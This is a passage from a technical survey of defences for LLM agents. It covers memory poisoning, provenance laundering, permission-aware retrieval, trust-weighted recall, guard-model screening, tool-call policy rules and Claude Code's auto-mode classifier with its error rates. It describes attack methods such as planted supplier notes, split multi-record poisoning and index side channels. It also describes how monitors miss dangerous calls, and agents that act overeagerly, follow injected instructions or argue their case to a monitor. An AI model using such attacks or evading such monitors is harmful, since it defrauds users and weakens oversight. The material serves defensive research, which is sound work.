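Two of the six legitimate entries were about the patient in question. They took places that the malicious records would otherwise have filled and gave the model correct examples to follow. Retrieving ten entries instead of three brought the malicious records back. Increasing the attack queries from two to four had no significant effect.

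The attack's difficulty depends on how many correct entries resemble the victim's question. Sunil and colleagues' results therefore don't show that the attack would be even harder in a real hospital system with millions of records, as they expect. In Karunanidhi's experiment, each question had around 250 genuine exchanges, and the false memories still ranked first because they resembled the question more closely. The hospital agent also measured similarity by counting differing characters, and its test used only one question about one pair of patients. Still, the hospital result suggests that the travel assistant is most vulnerable on subjects it has no notes on yet. A company could reduce this risk by filling the memory with verified entries before anyone uses the assistant.

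The same researchers built a write check that gives each entry a trust score between 0 and 1. A guard model judges whether the content is safe and relevant, and further checks adjust the score. With GPT-4o-mini, the highest score was 0.4 and the check rejected all 23 entries that reached it, so the agent was safe but remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the check accepted 82 of 151 entries, all with a score of 1.0, and 54 of the 82 were malicious. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because the malicious entries already had the highest possible score.

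Sunil and colleagues conclude that the score measured the model's confidence rather than the entry's safety. They suggest checking claims against a database that the agent cannot change. For the travel assistant, that would be the supplier table.

### Recording where a note came from

When no such table exists, the runtime can at least record the note's origin. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, describe a system, MemLineage, that stores several things with every entry:

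- who wrote it, whether a user, an agent, a tool or an outside source;
- fingerprints of the original data and of the model's context at the time;
- a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external);
- the earlier entries that influenced it, called its parents, each with a weight from 0 to 1;
- the time, and a cryptographic signature by the writer.

An append-only log holds a fingerprint of each entry, so nobody can alter or delete one unnoticed. The signature proves who wrote the entry, but the assistant's note about the supplier would also have a valid signature, because the assistant did write it. The note's parents link it to the web page.

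MemLineage calculates the trust level of a new entry $c$ from its parents $P_c$:

$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the parent's weight $w(p,c)$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Higher numbers mean less trust, so the new entry takes the level of the least trusted parent whose weight exceeds $\tau$. If the strike page has level 3 and a weight of 0.9, the note gets level 3, even if the assistant also read the company's trusted travel policy. The assistant can still use the note to answer questions, but MemLineage refuses a payment based on it.

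The difficulty lies in the weights. The simplest method gives every parent in the context a weight of 1. This misses no influence among the recorded parents, but it makes a note untrusted even if the model only glanced at an outside page. Alternatively, a second model can estimate each parent's influence, which avoids many unnecessary restrictions but lets errors build up. Ouyang and Hou consider a judge whose estimates start at 0.9 and fall by 30 per cent with each rewriting. By the fifth rewriting the weight is

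$$0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$$

With a threshold of 0.3, the link to the web page is then too weak to count, and the note becomes fully trusted. The same happens if the runtime fails to record the page as a parent. Ouyang and Hou offer a stricter setting that refuses sensitive actions based on notes without parents, but it also blocks an employee's own reminder to send an email.

In the main test, MemLineage stopped all three types of memory attack, while signatures alone stopped only one. The test was a scripted simulation with the attacks and the agent's reactions fixed in advance, so it shows that the rules work as intended but not how often they would help in practice. In small tests with live models, GPT-5.3-Codex performed the harmful action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few runs, the true rate under MemLineage could still be as high as 16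 per cent.

### How a summary erases its source

Many agents store short summaries instead of the text they read, and a summary can change where a claim seems to come from. The strike page's claim about an approved supplier might be stored as "The employee's company uses this firm for urgent rebooking", with no sign that it came from a web page. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, call this memory provenance laundering.

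Researchers asked several open models to write helpful memories without telling them to keep track of sources. In tests based on AgentDojo's tasks, between 96 and 100 per cent of the resulting memories presented outside content as the user's own history or an established procedure. This often did no immediate harm. With one small model, only 8 per cent of the attacks led to a harmful action, although 99 per cent of the memories no longer showed where their content came from. A test that counts only harmful actions would miss most of the cases in which the source was lost.

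Filtering the summaries afterwards worked poorly. On memories based on real AgentDojo runs, a filter for risky content let 52 per cent of attacks through and blocked 23 per cent of legitimate actions. Asking a model to infer each memory's source from its wording did no better. A strict version blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive one let 98 per cent of attacks through. The runtime therefore has to record the source before the model writes the summary.

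Xu and colleagues' solution, published in July 2026, is a "non-amplification firewall", which prevents a summary from having more authority than its sources. It uses six levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. For a claim $q$ in a memory $m$, the rule is

$$\text{auth}(q, m) \preceq \min \{\text{auth}(o_i) : o_i \in \text{supp}(q)\}$$

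where $\text{supp}(q)$ is the set of observations that support the claim. The rule applies to each claim separately, so one summary can contain a confirmed travel date and an unconfirmed supplier. Only a confirmation that the platform itself has recorded can raise a claim's authority, and it must match the user, the target and the type of action. Writing "confirmed by the user" in the memory has no effect.

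Before a tool call, the firewall finds the memories that mention the same target, such as the payee's account, and uses the least trusted one. Reading requires only external authority, but payments, messages and password changes require a user's confirmation. The travel assistant could therefore tell the employee about the false supplier but could not pay it based on the note.

In the main tests, no attack succeeded against the firewall, and the firewall allowed every confirmed action. In one of these tests, 93 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence. In another, which used 3,680 web pages, a filter for injection phrases let 61 per cent of the attacks through.

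These perfect scores partly reflect how the tests were built. Every legitimate action came with a recorded confirmation and no attack did, so a correct implementation could hardly fail. The comparisons with incomplete versions are more informative. A version that described the source in the memory's text but didn't check it before an action let one group of attacks succeed 97 per cent of the time. A version that checked authority without a reliable record of the source blocked nearly all attacks in most tests, but also blocked nearly all confirmed actions.

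The firewall also depends on accurate records. When Xu and colleagues forged 10 per cent of the confirmations, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded. When they deleted the recorded origin of 20 per cent of the memories, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions the firewall allowed fell to 81 per cent.

The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who persuade a real user to confirm something false. An employee stranded at an airport has little reason to question a firm that the assistant describes as approved, and may confirm the payment at once. The travel team is better placed to confirm a new supplier because it maintains the table of approved ones.

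## Deciding what may be recalled from memory and documents

Even a careful write check will let some false notes through, and the company's older documents may never have been checked. A monitor at recall therefore decides which stored items may enter the model's context. It checks whether the user is allowed to see the item and whether the agent should rely on it. A colleague's itinerary could fail the first check because it is private, even if it is accurate. The note about the false supplier fails the second because it is wrong, although the employee is allowed to see it.

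### Whose permissions count

A search ranks items by how well they match the query, whoever owns them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, studied systems that several departments or customers share. They write the missing condition like this:

$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \ \wedge\ P(u, d) = \text{permit}\}$$

The system should return only documents that are relevant enough to the query and that the user has permission to read. In tests, when a system checked only relevance, 98 to 100 per cent of probes returned another customer's data, and adding the permission check stopped the leaks.

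The user in this formula is the employee, not the assistant. The travel assistant's own account can probably open every itinerary, because it books for the whole company. If searches run with that account's rights, any employee can ask where the finance director is staying next week and get an answer. The runtime therefore has to attach the employee's identity to every search and every tool call that reads data. It also has to recheck the employee's access on each turn, because private text can otherwise remain in a long conversation after that access ends.

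The check must come before the model reads the text. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may reveal anything in its context. *MemArena* (2026) tests whether memory assistants withhold protected facts from the wrong people, and shows that an assistant may keep a secret only because it failed to find it. With one keyword search, the session containing the secret was missing from the top ten results for 77 per cent of 73 questions. A company that counted only leaks would mistake these search failures for good permissions, and an assistant with better search would probably leak more.

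*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that when several people share a conversation, the system should retrieve only documents that every active participant may read. If the employee adds an outside travel agent to a chat, the company's negotiated hotel rates should stop appearing in it. Likewise, if the assistant derives a note from a private email, only people who may read the email should be able to read the note, as under the rule for combining labels.

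### Filtering before, during or after the search

Suppose an employee may read one in 50 of the company's travel documents, and a search returns the ten best matches. If the permission filter runs afterwards, and her documents match no better than anyone else's, there is only about an 18 per cent chance that even one of the ten is hers. The search has to collect many more candidates to make up for this. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate how many more with an inflation factor:

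$$\lambda = \left\lceil \frac{\text{documents in the index}}{\text{documents in the index that this role may read}} \right\rceil$$

Here $\lambda$ is 50, so a search that would normally keep 100 candidates has to keep 5,000.

The opposite approach is to build a separate index for each role. Every search then covers only permitted documents, but the system stores a shared document once for each role that may read it. In a small example with three roles, this took 1.5 times the storage of a single index. Han and colleagues built a compromise called VEDA, which groups documents by the exact set of roles that may read them and copies some groups within a storage limit. When each query came from a single role, VEDA ran 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE, an earlier system with several indexes. For users who may read most of the collection, searching a single index and then filtering the results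 is still more efficient.

A database can also apply the permission rule during the search, which Arceo and Narsing recommend for production systems. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for document retrieval, cites a test in which doing so reduced leaks between customers from 0.2 per cent to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two leaks, so the test is weak evidence. A better reason to trust such a rule is that it doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Filters that do are less dependable. The same survey reports that the recall of one type of confidentiality filter fell to 74 per cent when users left out the name of the project they were asking about. Fixed rules, however, depend on correct labels, and some defences remained vulnerable when 5 to 10 per cent of the documents were mislabelled.

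A shared search index can reveal something about a document without returning it. Many search engines give rare words more weight and measure rarity across the whole collection, so the order of an employee's results can depend on documents she isn't allowed to read. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes how earlier researchers used such statistics to find out whether a chosen word occurred in private documents.

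Several accounts working together can learn more about what an index contains than one account can. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) tested a service that adds random noise to its similarity scores. One account trying to tell whether a particular item was in the index scored 0.598, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty. Twenty accounts together scored 0.814, and adding more noise reduced their score to 0.611.

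Arceo and Narsing exclude side channels from their guarantee. A separate index for the most sensitive documents, such as requests for medical travel, avoids the problem but takes some extra storage. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) also discusses newer schemes that build the permission into each document's embedding, the list of numbers that a similarity search compares. Queries and documents then match only if they fall under the same policy.

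### When trust outweighs similarity

Permission checks don't stop the false supplier, because the employee may read her own assistant's notes. One possible defence is to rank items from trusted sources higher. Aegis, the memory layer in Karunanidhi's poisoning experiment, gives each memory $m$ a score for the query $q$:

$$\text{score}(m) = w_s \cdot \text{sim}(q, m) + w_t \cdot \tau(m) + \ldots$$

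Here $\text{sim}$ is the similarity to the query, and $\tau$ is a fixed trust value for the channel the memory came through. $\tau$ is 0 for untrusted channels and 0.7 for internal ones, such as the user's own messages. The remaining terms account for factors such as age.

Take a genuine internal memory $g$ and a false untrusted one $f$, and suppose that the remaining terms are equal. The genuine memory ranks higher if

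$$w_s \cdot \text{sim}(q, g) + 0.7\, w_t > w_s \cdot \text{sim}(q, f)$$

which rearranges to

$$\text{sim}(q, f) - \text{sim}(q, g) < \frac{0.7\, w_t}{w_s}$$

The right-hand side is the largest similarity advantage that trust can overcome. Aegis shipped with $w_t = 0.15$ and $w_s = 0.60$, which gives a margin of 0.175. The false entries reused the wording of the questions, which made them 0.32 more similar to the query than the genuine evidence, so they usually still ranked higher. Karunanidhi then tried $w_t = 0.35$ and $w_s = 0.45$, which raises the margin to 0.544.

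| Ranking | Margin | Accuracy | Share of results that were false | False entry ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust term | 0 | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Shipped weights | 0.175 | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Larger trust weight | 0.544 | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

Accuracy without any attack was 0.850. The shipped weights made no measurable difference, while the larger trust weight recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. It couldn't recover the rest because the search returns 15 memories, and a false entry can mislead the model wherever it ranks among them. On average, 1.3 of the three false entries per question were still in the results.

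### What the larger weight excludes

In that experiment, only the false entries were untrusted, so the trust value showed which entries were false. Karunanidhi built two more collections to see what happens when this isn't true.

In one, he kept the false entries and also marked about 19 per cent of the collection, all of it harmless conversation, as untrusted, so about 94 per cent of the untrusted material was harmless. The larger weight still raised accuracy from 0.3167 to 0.7000. He treats 0.7000 as an upper bound because the harmless conversations he marked contained no answers, so the larger weight removed distractions along with the false entries.

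The other collection contained no attack, but the conversations containing the answers were untrusted. Accuracy fell from 0.8583 to 0.0417 because none of these conversations appeared in the results for any of the 120 questions. The model usually responded that it didn't know the answer. An attacker could cause this failure by getting genuine information into memory through an untrusted channel, and an engineer could cause it accidentally by giving a reliable source too low a trust level.

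This is an extreme case, but Karunanidhi expects the loss to grow in proportion to the share of evidence that is untrusted. If a tenth is untrusted, the agent becomes unable to answer about a tenth of the questions it could have answered. The travel assistant would be badly affected because cancellations, fares and hotel confirmations all come from outside the company, and often no internal source repeats them.

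The larger weight may favour an attacker over an honest outsider. An untrusted memory enters the results only if fewer than 15 internal memories are within 0.544 of it in similarity. Some of the false entries got in because they imitated the question, while none of the genuine outside answers did. The two results come from different collections, but one would expect this difference from the formula.

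Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight is usable in this kind of score, but he measured only two. Weights of 0.25 for trust and 0.50 for similarity, for example, would give a margin of 0.35, just enough to overcome the average false entry. Genuine outside answers would still rank below any internal memory whose similarity is within 0.35 of theirs. His conclusion is therefore plausible, but it depends on how widely similarities vary in a given collection.

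Karunanidhi suggests reserving places in the search results instead. The search might keep 12 of its 15 places for trusted memories and allow at most three untrusted ones. An attacker's text then can't exceed the untrusted limit, however similar it is to the question, and a genuine message from an airline is no longer excluded just because it came from outside. He has neither built nor tested this. A limit of three would not have helped against his own attack, which took exactly three places. A limit of one would have let in a single false entry, probably ahead of any honest outside message on the same subject. Reserved places can stop false entries from filling the results, but the agent still has to decide how far to believe the ones that get in.

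*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a different method of weighting sources by reliability on ten models. Overall, the method only reduced the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour from 62.55 to 52.42 per cent. The success rate of attacks using a single false record barely changed, from 45.4 to 43.7 per cent, but for attacks split across several records it fell from 51.7 to 17.0 per cent.

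In the travel assistant's case, a split attack might consist of one note that the company has a second rebooking supplier, another that this supplier is faster, and a third with the supplier's account number. Each looks harmless when the assistant saves it. The attack needs all three in the same context, so weighting can defeat it by pushing just one out of the results. Weighting did better against these attacks than a consistency check run when each note was saved, which left 22.5 per cent of them successful.

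### Screening recalled items with a guard model

A guard model at recall has an advantage over one at the time of writing, because it also receives the request that the memory is supposed to help with. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, published such a screen in July 2026. It judges each recalled memory and drops it if any of these applies:

- The memory isn't relevant to the current request.
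- It contains instructions, unless they come from a trusted source.
- It comes from an untrusted outside source and makes a claim that nobody can verify.
- It contradicts trusted information.

Researchers tested 16 attacks, delivered by email and calendar invitation, on five memory systems with four models each. Without a defence, the agents stored the planted text about 98 per cent of the time, and it changed their behaviour in about 60 per cent of cases. Ordinary injection detectors did little against texts that used polite requests and false facts. DataFilter caught none of these and PromptArmor caught 6 per cent, although PromptArmor caught 85 per cent of the texts worded as commands.

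Torres and colleagues combined the screen with a write policy. With the strictest policy, fewer than 12 per cent of attacks succeeded on average on three of the models, and 20 per cent on the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. They never tested the screen alone, so it is hard to tell how much it contributed. On the first three models, the write policy let only 15 per cent of attacks into memory. If 60 per cent of those had taken effect, about 9 per cent of attacks would have succeeded without any screen. The screen probably did more on Llama, where the write policy let in 77 per cent.

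The cost in usefulness seems small. In a simulated working week with one of the memory systems, the screen or the strictest policy reduced the match between the agent's answers and the reference answers by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the attackers did not know about the screen. Its rule against unverifiable outside claims would also be risky for the travel assistant, because a hotel's message about a new check-in time is just such a claim. ("Measuring and limiting the cost of monitoring" covers false alarms at recall.)

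A screen that checks memories one at a time may also miss the split attack on the rebooking supplier. Checking all the recalled memories together, along with the action they seem to support, would work better.

### Can a filter that judges only content be certified?

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, claims to prove that a deterministic filter cannot guarantee to keep harmful memories out of the context if it looks only at the content of the memory and the query. According to the theorem, an attacker with unlimited attempts can always find a harmful memory that the filter admits.

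The proof assumes that for any query and any similarity threshold, some fluent text meets the threshold. The attacker writes a long passage on the query's subject and adds a false claim. The claim is a small part of the passage, so it hardly changes the embedding. The passage therefore satisfies "any threshold-based criterion", and Sharma concludes that $f$ admits it.

This last step covers only filters that compare a score with a threshold, but the theorem is about every deterministic filter that judges content. As worded, the theorem is false. A filter that rejects everything is deterministic and judges only content, yet no harmful memory gets past it. A more useful counterexample is a filter that has a built-in list of approved suppliers and rejects any text naming another firm. The assumption is about similarity, which neither filter uses.

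A better argument drops the assumption about similarity and instead requires the filter to be useful. Karunanidhi's point about playlists then applies to recall. Any filter that judges only content, with or without a threshold, and admits "This firm is our approved supplier" at a company where it is true will also admit it at a company where it is false.

The filter can avoid the problem if it has information from outside the text, such as a record of origin or the company's supplier table. Sharma's conclusion that a defence needs a record of origin made at the time of writing is therefore too strong.

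### What SMSR guarantees

SMSR has two parts. In the first, a server signs each memory with a secret key when the agent saves it, and the search ignores any memory without a valid signature. Someone who breaks into the database without the key has practically no chance of adding a memory that the agent will use. In the tests, no attack using unsigned memories succeeded. But the note about the false supplier would have a valid signature, as it would in MemLineage.

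The second part limits the influence of such notes by drawing lots. The search finds the $m$ best signed memories, and the agent answers the question several times, each time from $k$ of them drawn at random. A judge model sorts the answers into correct, malicious and neither, and the largest group wins. If $t$ of the $m$ memories are false, the chance that a draw contains none of them is

$$p = \binom{m-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

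With $m = 20$, $k = 5$ and one false memory, $p$ is 0.75. In the worst case, every draw that includes the false memory produces a malicious answer. The attack then wins if this happens in at least three of five draws, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, 0.25^i \cdot 0.75^{5-i} \approx 0.104$$

A single false memory can determine the result at most 10.4 per cent of the time, however persuasive it is. The bound rises to 40 per cent with two false memories and 68 per cent with three, which is the number Karunanidhi planted for each question. The guarantee is useful only if something else, such as a limit on how much each source may write, keeps the number of false memories very low.

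In Sharma's test with one false memory, 8.0 per cent of 450 attacks succeeded. In a more realistic test, where the agent itself saved the false memory after a conversation with the attacker, the success rate fell from 65.3 to 5.3 per cent. A-MemGuard, an older method without a guarantee, did better in the first test, where 3.8 per cent of attacks succeeded. It compares an answer based on memory with one based only on the model's general knowledge, and uses the general-knowledge answer if they differ. This probably makes it reject true facts about the company too, because the model's general knowledge doesn't include them.

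The judge is a weak point in SMSR. To label an answer malicious, it needs some indication of the correct one, and a company often stores a fact in memory because the model lacks it. A judge that only groups answers by meaning would avoid this problem. Comparing exact wording doesn't work, because honest answers vary in their phrasing while the false claim tends to come out the same each time. In one small test, the attack won 93 per cent of the votes when answers were compared by wording and 13 per cent when they were compared by the judge's verdict.

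Drawing lots is also as likely to leave out a true memory as a false one. If only one of the 20 memories records the company's real supplier, it has a 10.4 per cent chance of appearing in most of the draws. Sharma found that the agent answered 85 per cent of ordinary questions correctly with SMSR and 90 per cent without it, but the store apparently held only ten memories, so each one appeared in half of the draws. With 20, the travel assistant might often reply that it doesn't know the supplier, unless several notes recorded it.

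## Checking tool calls before they run

When the false supplier returns in the assistant's notes and the model requests a payment, the money is still in the company's account. The runtime holds the tool call, and a monitor can examine it before anything happens. The preparation starts earlier, when the company connects the tool. A full set of checks has five steps:

1. A monitor scans each tool's description before the model receives it.
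2. The runtime offers the model only the tools that the task needs.
3. When the model requests a call, a policy engine, which is a program that applies written rules, tests the arguments.
4. A guard model judges the calls that the rules don't settle.
5. A monitor inspects the result before the model receives it.

The fixed rules run before the guard model because they are fast, predictable and unaffected by persuasive wording.

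### Descriptions and tool lists

Scanning a tool's description is meant to catch tool poisoning, in which instructions are hidden in the description. Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of checks for this and later steps, in April 2026. The toolkit operates between the agent and its tool servers. According to Microsoft, it scans descriptions for hidden instructions and for tool names that imitate trusted ones, then flags or blocks suspicious tools.

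This is another text screen, so it probably misses plain false statements, such as a description that calls a tool "the company's preferred booking service". But descriptions are easier to protect than web pages because there are few of them and they rarely change. A person can read each one, and the runtime can store a fingerprint of the approved text and withhold the tool if the text changes. These checks don't show what the server does with the data it receives.

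Restricting the list of tools is simpler. If an employee only wants news about a rail strike, the assistant needs neither the payment tool nor the mail tool, so the runtime can block both, and an injection on the strike page can't get them to run. This doesn't help with the cancelled flight, because rebooking requires a payment.

### A rule for payments

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine*, a specification for the toolkit, defines a rule as a condition paired with an action. The condition has a field, an operator and a value, such as "amount, at most, 500". Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a version of the toolkit for Strands Agents, a framework for building agents. In that version, a rule for the travel assistant's payments might look like this:

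```yaml
policies:
  - name: pay-approved-suppliers
    effect: allow
    actions: ["pay_invoice"]
    principals: ["User::*"]
    conditions:
      payee_account: {in: [accounts in the supplier table]}
      amount_eur: {lte: 500}
```

The rule allows any employee's assistant to pay up to €500 to an account in the supplier table. No second rule is needed to forbid other payments, because Strands Agents denies any call that no rule allows. A working file would need the exact syntax for the conditions, and the runtime would have to supply the account and the amount as fields.

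| Proposed payment | Decision |
|---|---|
| €180 to a hotel in the table | Allowed |
| €180 to the false supplier | Denied |
| €900 to an airline in the table | Denied |
| €450 to the same hotel, three times | Allowed each time |

The denied €900 payment may be for a legitimate ticket. A "steer" rule returns guidance to the agent instead of a plain refusal. Here, the guidance could be to prepare the booking and leave the payment to the travel team.

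The three payments of €450 get through because Microsoft's toolkit checks each call separately. It doesn't detect harmful sequences of permitted calls, although Microsoft plans to add this. For payments, the company using the toolkit could keep a running total outside the agent and check it as another field. Other harmful sequences are harder to describe. For example, if one rule lets the assistant read itineraries and another lets it send mail, the assistant can mail an itinerary to a stranger.

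Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* also acknowledges that the toolkit doesn't detect injections that corrupt the agent's reasoning. This seems to conflict with the announcement's claim that the toolkit catches poisoned tool results. Presumably, inspecting results catches some recognisable attacks, and the rules have to limit the harm from the rest.

Rules are still much better than relying on safety instructions in the prompt. Microsoft tested an agent that had only such instructions on 45 adversarial requests and 15 valid ones. It reports a violation rate of 26.67 per cent and says that more than a quarter of the adversarial requests succeeded, which would be 12 of the 45. The test was small and internal, and it covered only prompt instructions, so it doesn't show how well the toolkit works.

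### Calls that a rule cannot settle

Suppose the assistant is about to cancel a hotel booking. The call is legitimate if the employee asked for it and an attack if an instruction planted in an email caused it, but the tool name and arguments are the same in both cases. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) concludes that security depends on the relation between an action and its context. A defence has to check whether the task and the action fit the user's purpose, whether the instructions came from a trusted source, and whether information stays within its permissions.

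A guard model can attempt some of this checking. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to judge each call before it runs, based on the user's request, the tool descriptions, and all earlier calls with their results. They generated training pairs of runs that are identical up to a point, after which the agent takes a harmful action in one and a safe action in the other. They added harmless runs with the same tools so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat a payment tool, for example, as suspicious in itself.

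Over-blocking was a serious problem for some earlier guards. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, AgentDoG caught 98.8 per cent of unsafe examples but also flagged 73.5 per cent of safe ones. The general-purpose model it was built on flagged only 1.1 per cent of safe examples but caught just 22.2 per cent of unsafe ones. StepGuard's training gives extra weight to whichever group, safe or unsafe, the model currently judges less accurately. Adding this weighting raised the share of AgentDojo tasks that a guarded agent completed from 85.3 to 90.7 per cent, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose only from 0.9 to 1.2 per cent.

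Averaged over AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, StepGuard cut successful attacks by 77.3 per cent, to about 5 per cent of attempts, and lowered task completion by 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, which measures whether agents carry out harmful requests, it lowered the harm score from 22.8 to 3.4 but also reduced completion of harmless tasks from 70.9 to 52.8 per cent. The researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the guard. Such an attacker could place text aimed at StepGuard in the tool results it reads.

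### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic avoids that risk in Claude Code's auto mode, which it announced on 24 March 2026 in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Until then, users had to approve most commands and file changes themselves or turn the prompts off. In auto mode, a guard model that Anthropic calls the classifier makes these decisions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go further than the user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, follow an injected instruction, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to overeager actions and honest mistakes, because it had real examples of both. In one example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone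 else.

Each call goes through up to three tiers:

- **Tier 1** allows calls that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and calls that match the user's own rules. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
- **Tier 2** allows edits inside the project's directory, which the user can review with version control.
- **Tier 3** sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, and the creation of subagents.

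A similar scheme for the travel assistant would allow fare searches in the first tier and itinerary drafts in the second. The fixed rules would reject any payment to an unknown account, and mail and bookings would then go to the guard model.

The classifier works in two stages. First it answers with a single token, block or allow, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is "allow", the call runs. If it is "block", the same model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Most calls pass the first stage, so the classifier rarely writes out its reasoning. Qwen Code, another coding agent, has adopted the same design, and its documentation page *Auto Mode* likewise says that fixed prohibitions apply before the classifier runs.

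The classifier's prompt has a fixed part and three parts that a company can edit to set what to trust, what to block and which exceptions to make. The fixed part tells the classifier to judge what an action would do, not how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. The classifier also treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it.

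After a call runs, a separate probe on Anthropic's server scans the result. If the result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning before passing it on. Anthropic does not say whether the probe reads the text or the model's internal states. To succeed, an injection must get past the probe or take over the agent despite the warning, and then produce a call that the classifier labels as safe and in line with the user's request.

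Delegation could undermine this, because a subagent receives its task in the place where a user's message normally goes. If the main agent decides unprompted to delete some files and delegates the job, the subagent's classifier would treat the deletion as the user's request. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while the user's messages are still available for comparison. The subagent's calls go through the same tiers. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case it followed instructions planted in something it read. If the review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a warning at the top.

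### What the classifier is not allowed to read

In the March design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because the agent might argue for its own action, for example by claiming the user had implicitly approved it. It also removes tool results because injected text usually arrives in them. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the call because the user didn't ask for it.

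Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the prose and the tool results, possibly because a longer record is harder to read and contains the agent's own account of events. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

A classifier that doesn't see tool results can't determine where an argument came from. Suppose the employee writes, "My flight is cancelled, get me home tonight", and the assistant requests a payment to a firm that the employee didn't name. The assistant may have taken the firm from the false note or looked up a genuine supplier in the company's table. The classifier sees neither source, so the note can't influence it, but the two payments look equally unauthorised. It would have to block both or allow both,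 unless its configuration listed the approved suppliers. This is a good reason to check payees with a fixed rule and use the guard model for requests such as cancelling a booking, where the employee's own words matter most.

### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic published these results for the classifier:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
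| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Auto mode would hardly be usable without the second stage, which removes about 95 per cent of the first stage's false alarms. If each task sent 50 harmless calls to the classifier and errors were independent, the first stage alone would wrongly block at least one call in 99 per cent of tasks. With both stages, that would happen in 18 per cent of tasks.

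But the second stage also releases some dangerous calls. The first stage catches 93.4 per cent of the real overeager actions and the two together catch 83 per cent, so the share of correctly flagged actions that the second stage lets go is

$$\frac{93.4 - 83}{93.4} \approx 0.11$$

or about 11 per cent. For the synthetic attempts, it is about 4 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user might have said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, without mentioning that the agent could overwrite the branch's history. Careful reasoning gives the model more opportunity to find something that resembles permission, which may be why the second stage lets these through.

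The 17 per cent figure is very uncertain. It corresponds to about 9 of the 52 cases, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The 11 per cent figure corresponds to only five or six cases. The first stage's 6.6 per cent isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

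Anthropic was testing its own product, and it seems to have tuned the first stage on the same 52 cases, which would make that stage's miss rate look better than it is. However, the company calls the 17 per cent "the honest number" and advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. The synthetic attempts give a more precise estimate, but they cover only one kind of harm, and Anthropic generated them itself.

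### What changed by late 2026

These results are for an older version of the classifier. By November 2026, Anthropic had replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the default classifier model, and auto mode was the default for new terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change partly with a study of human approvers (see "Handling blocked actions and contaminated memory").

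Claude Code now checks what would be lost before it runs a command that could discard unsaved work, and passes the answer to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of uploaded code is public, private or trusted. Anthropic added these checks after outside testers found attacks that got past the classifier ("Finding what the monitor misses" covers the tests). The checks give the classifier some of the facts it was missing without showing it arbitrary tool results. A travel company could do the same by having the runtime look up each payee in the supplier table and give the guard model only "listed" or "not listed".

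The classifier also reads the project's rule file, CLAUDE.md, so a user can write "never force push" once and influence both the agent and its monitor. But anyone else who can edit the file can influence them too. Anthropic does guard against this risk for the classifier's own special settings. The classifier ignores them if they are stored in the project's directory, because a downloaded project could include settings that weaken it.

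The classifier's rules now have an order of precedence. Hard prohibitions, such as the one on sending data to outsiders, apply whatever the user says. Softer ones can be overridden by listed exceptions or by a message that names the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises overwriting the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. This addresses most of the March misses, which came from misjudging what the user had consented to, but the rules are written in ordinary English and a model still has to interpret them.

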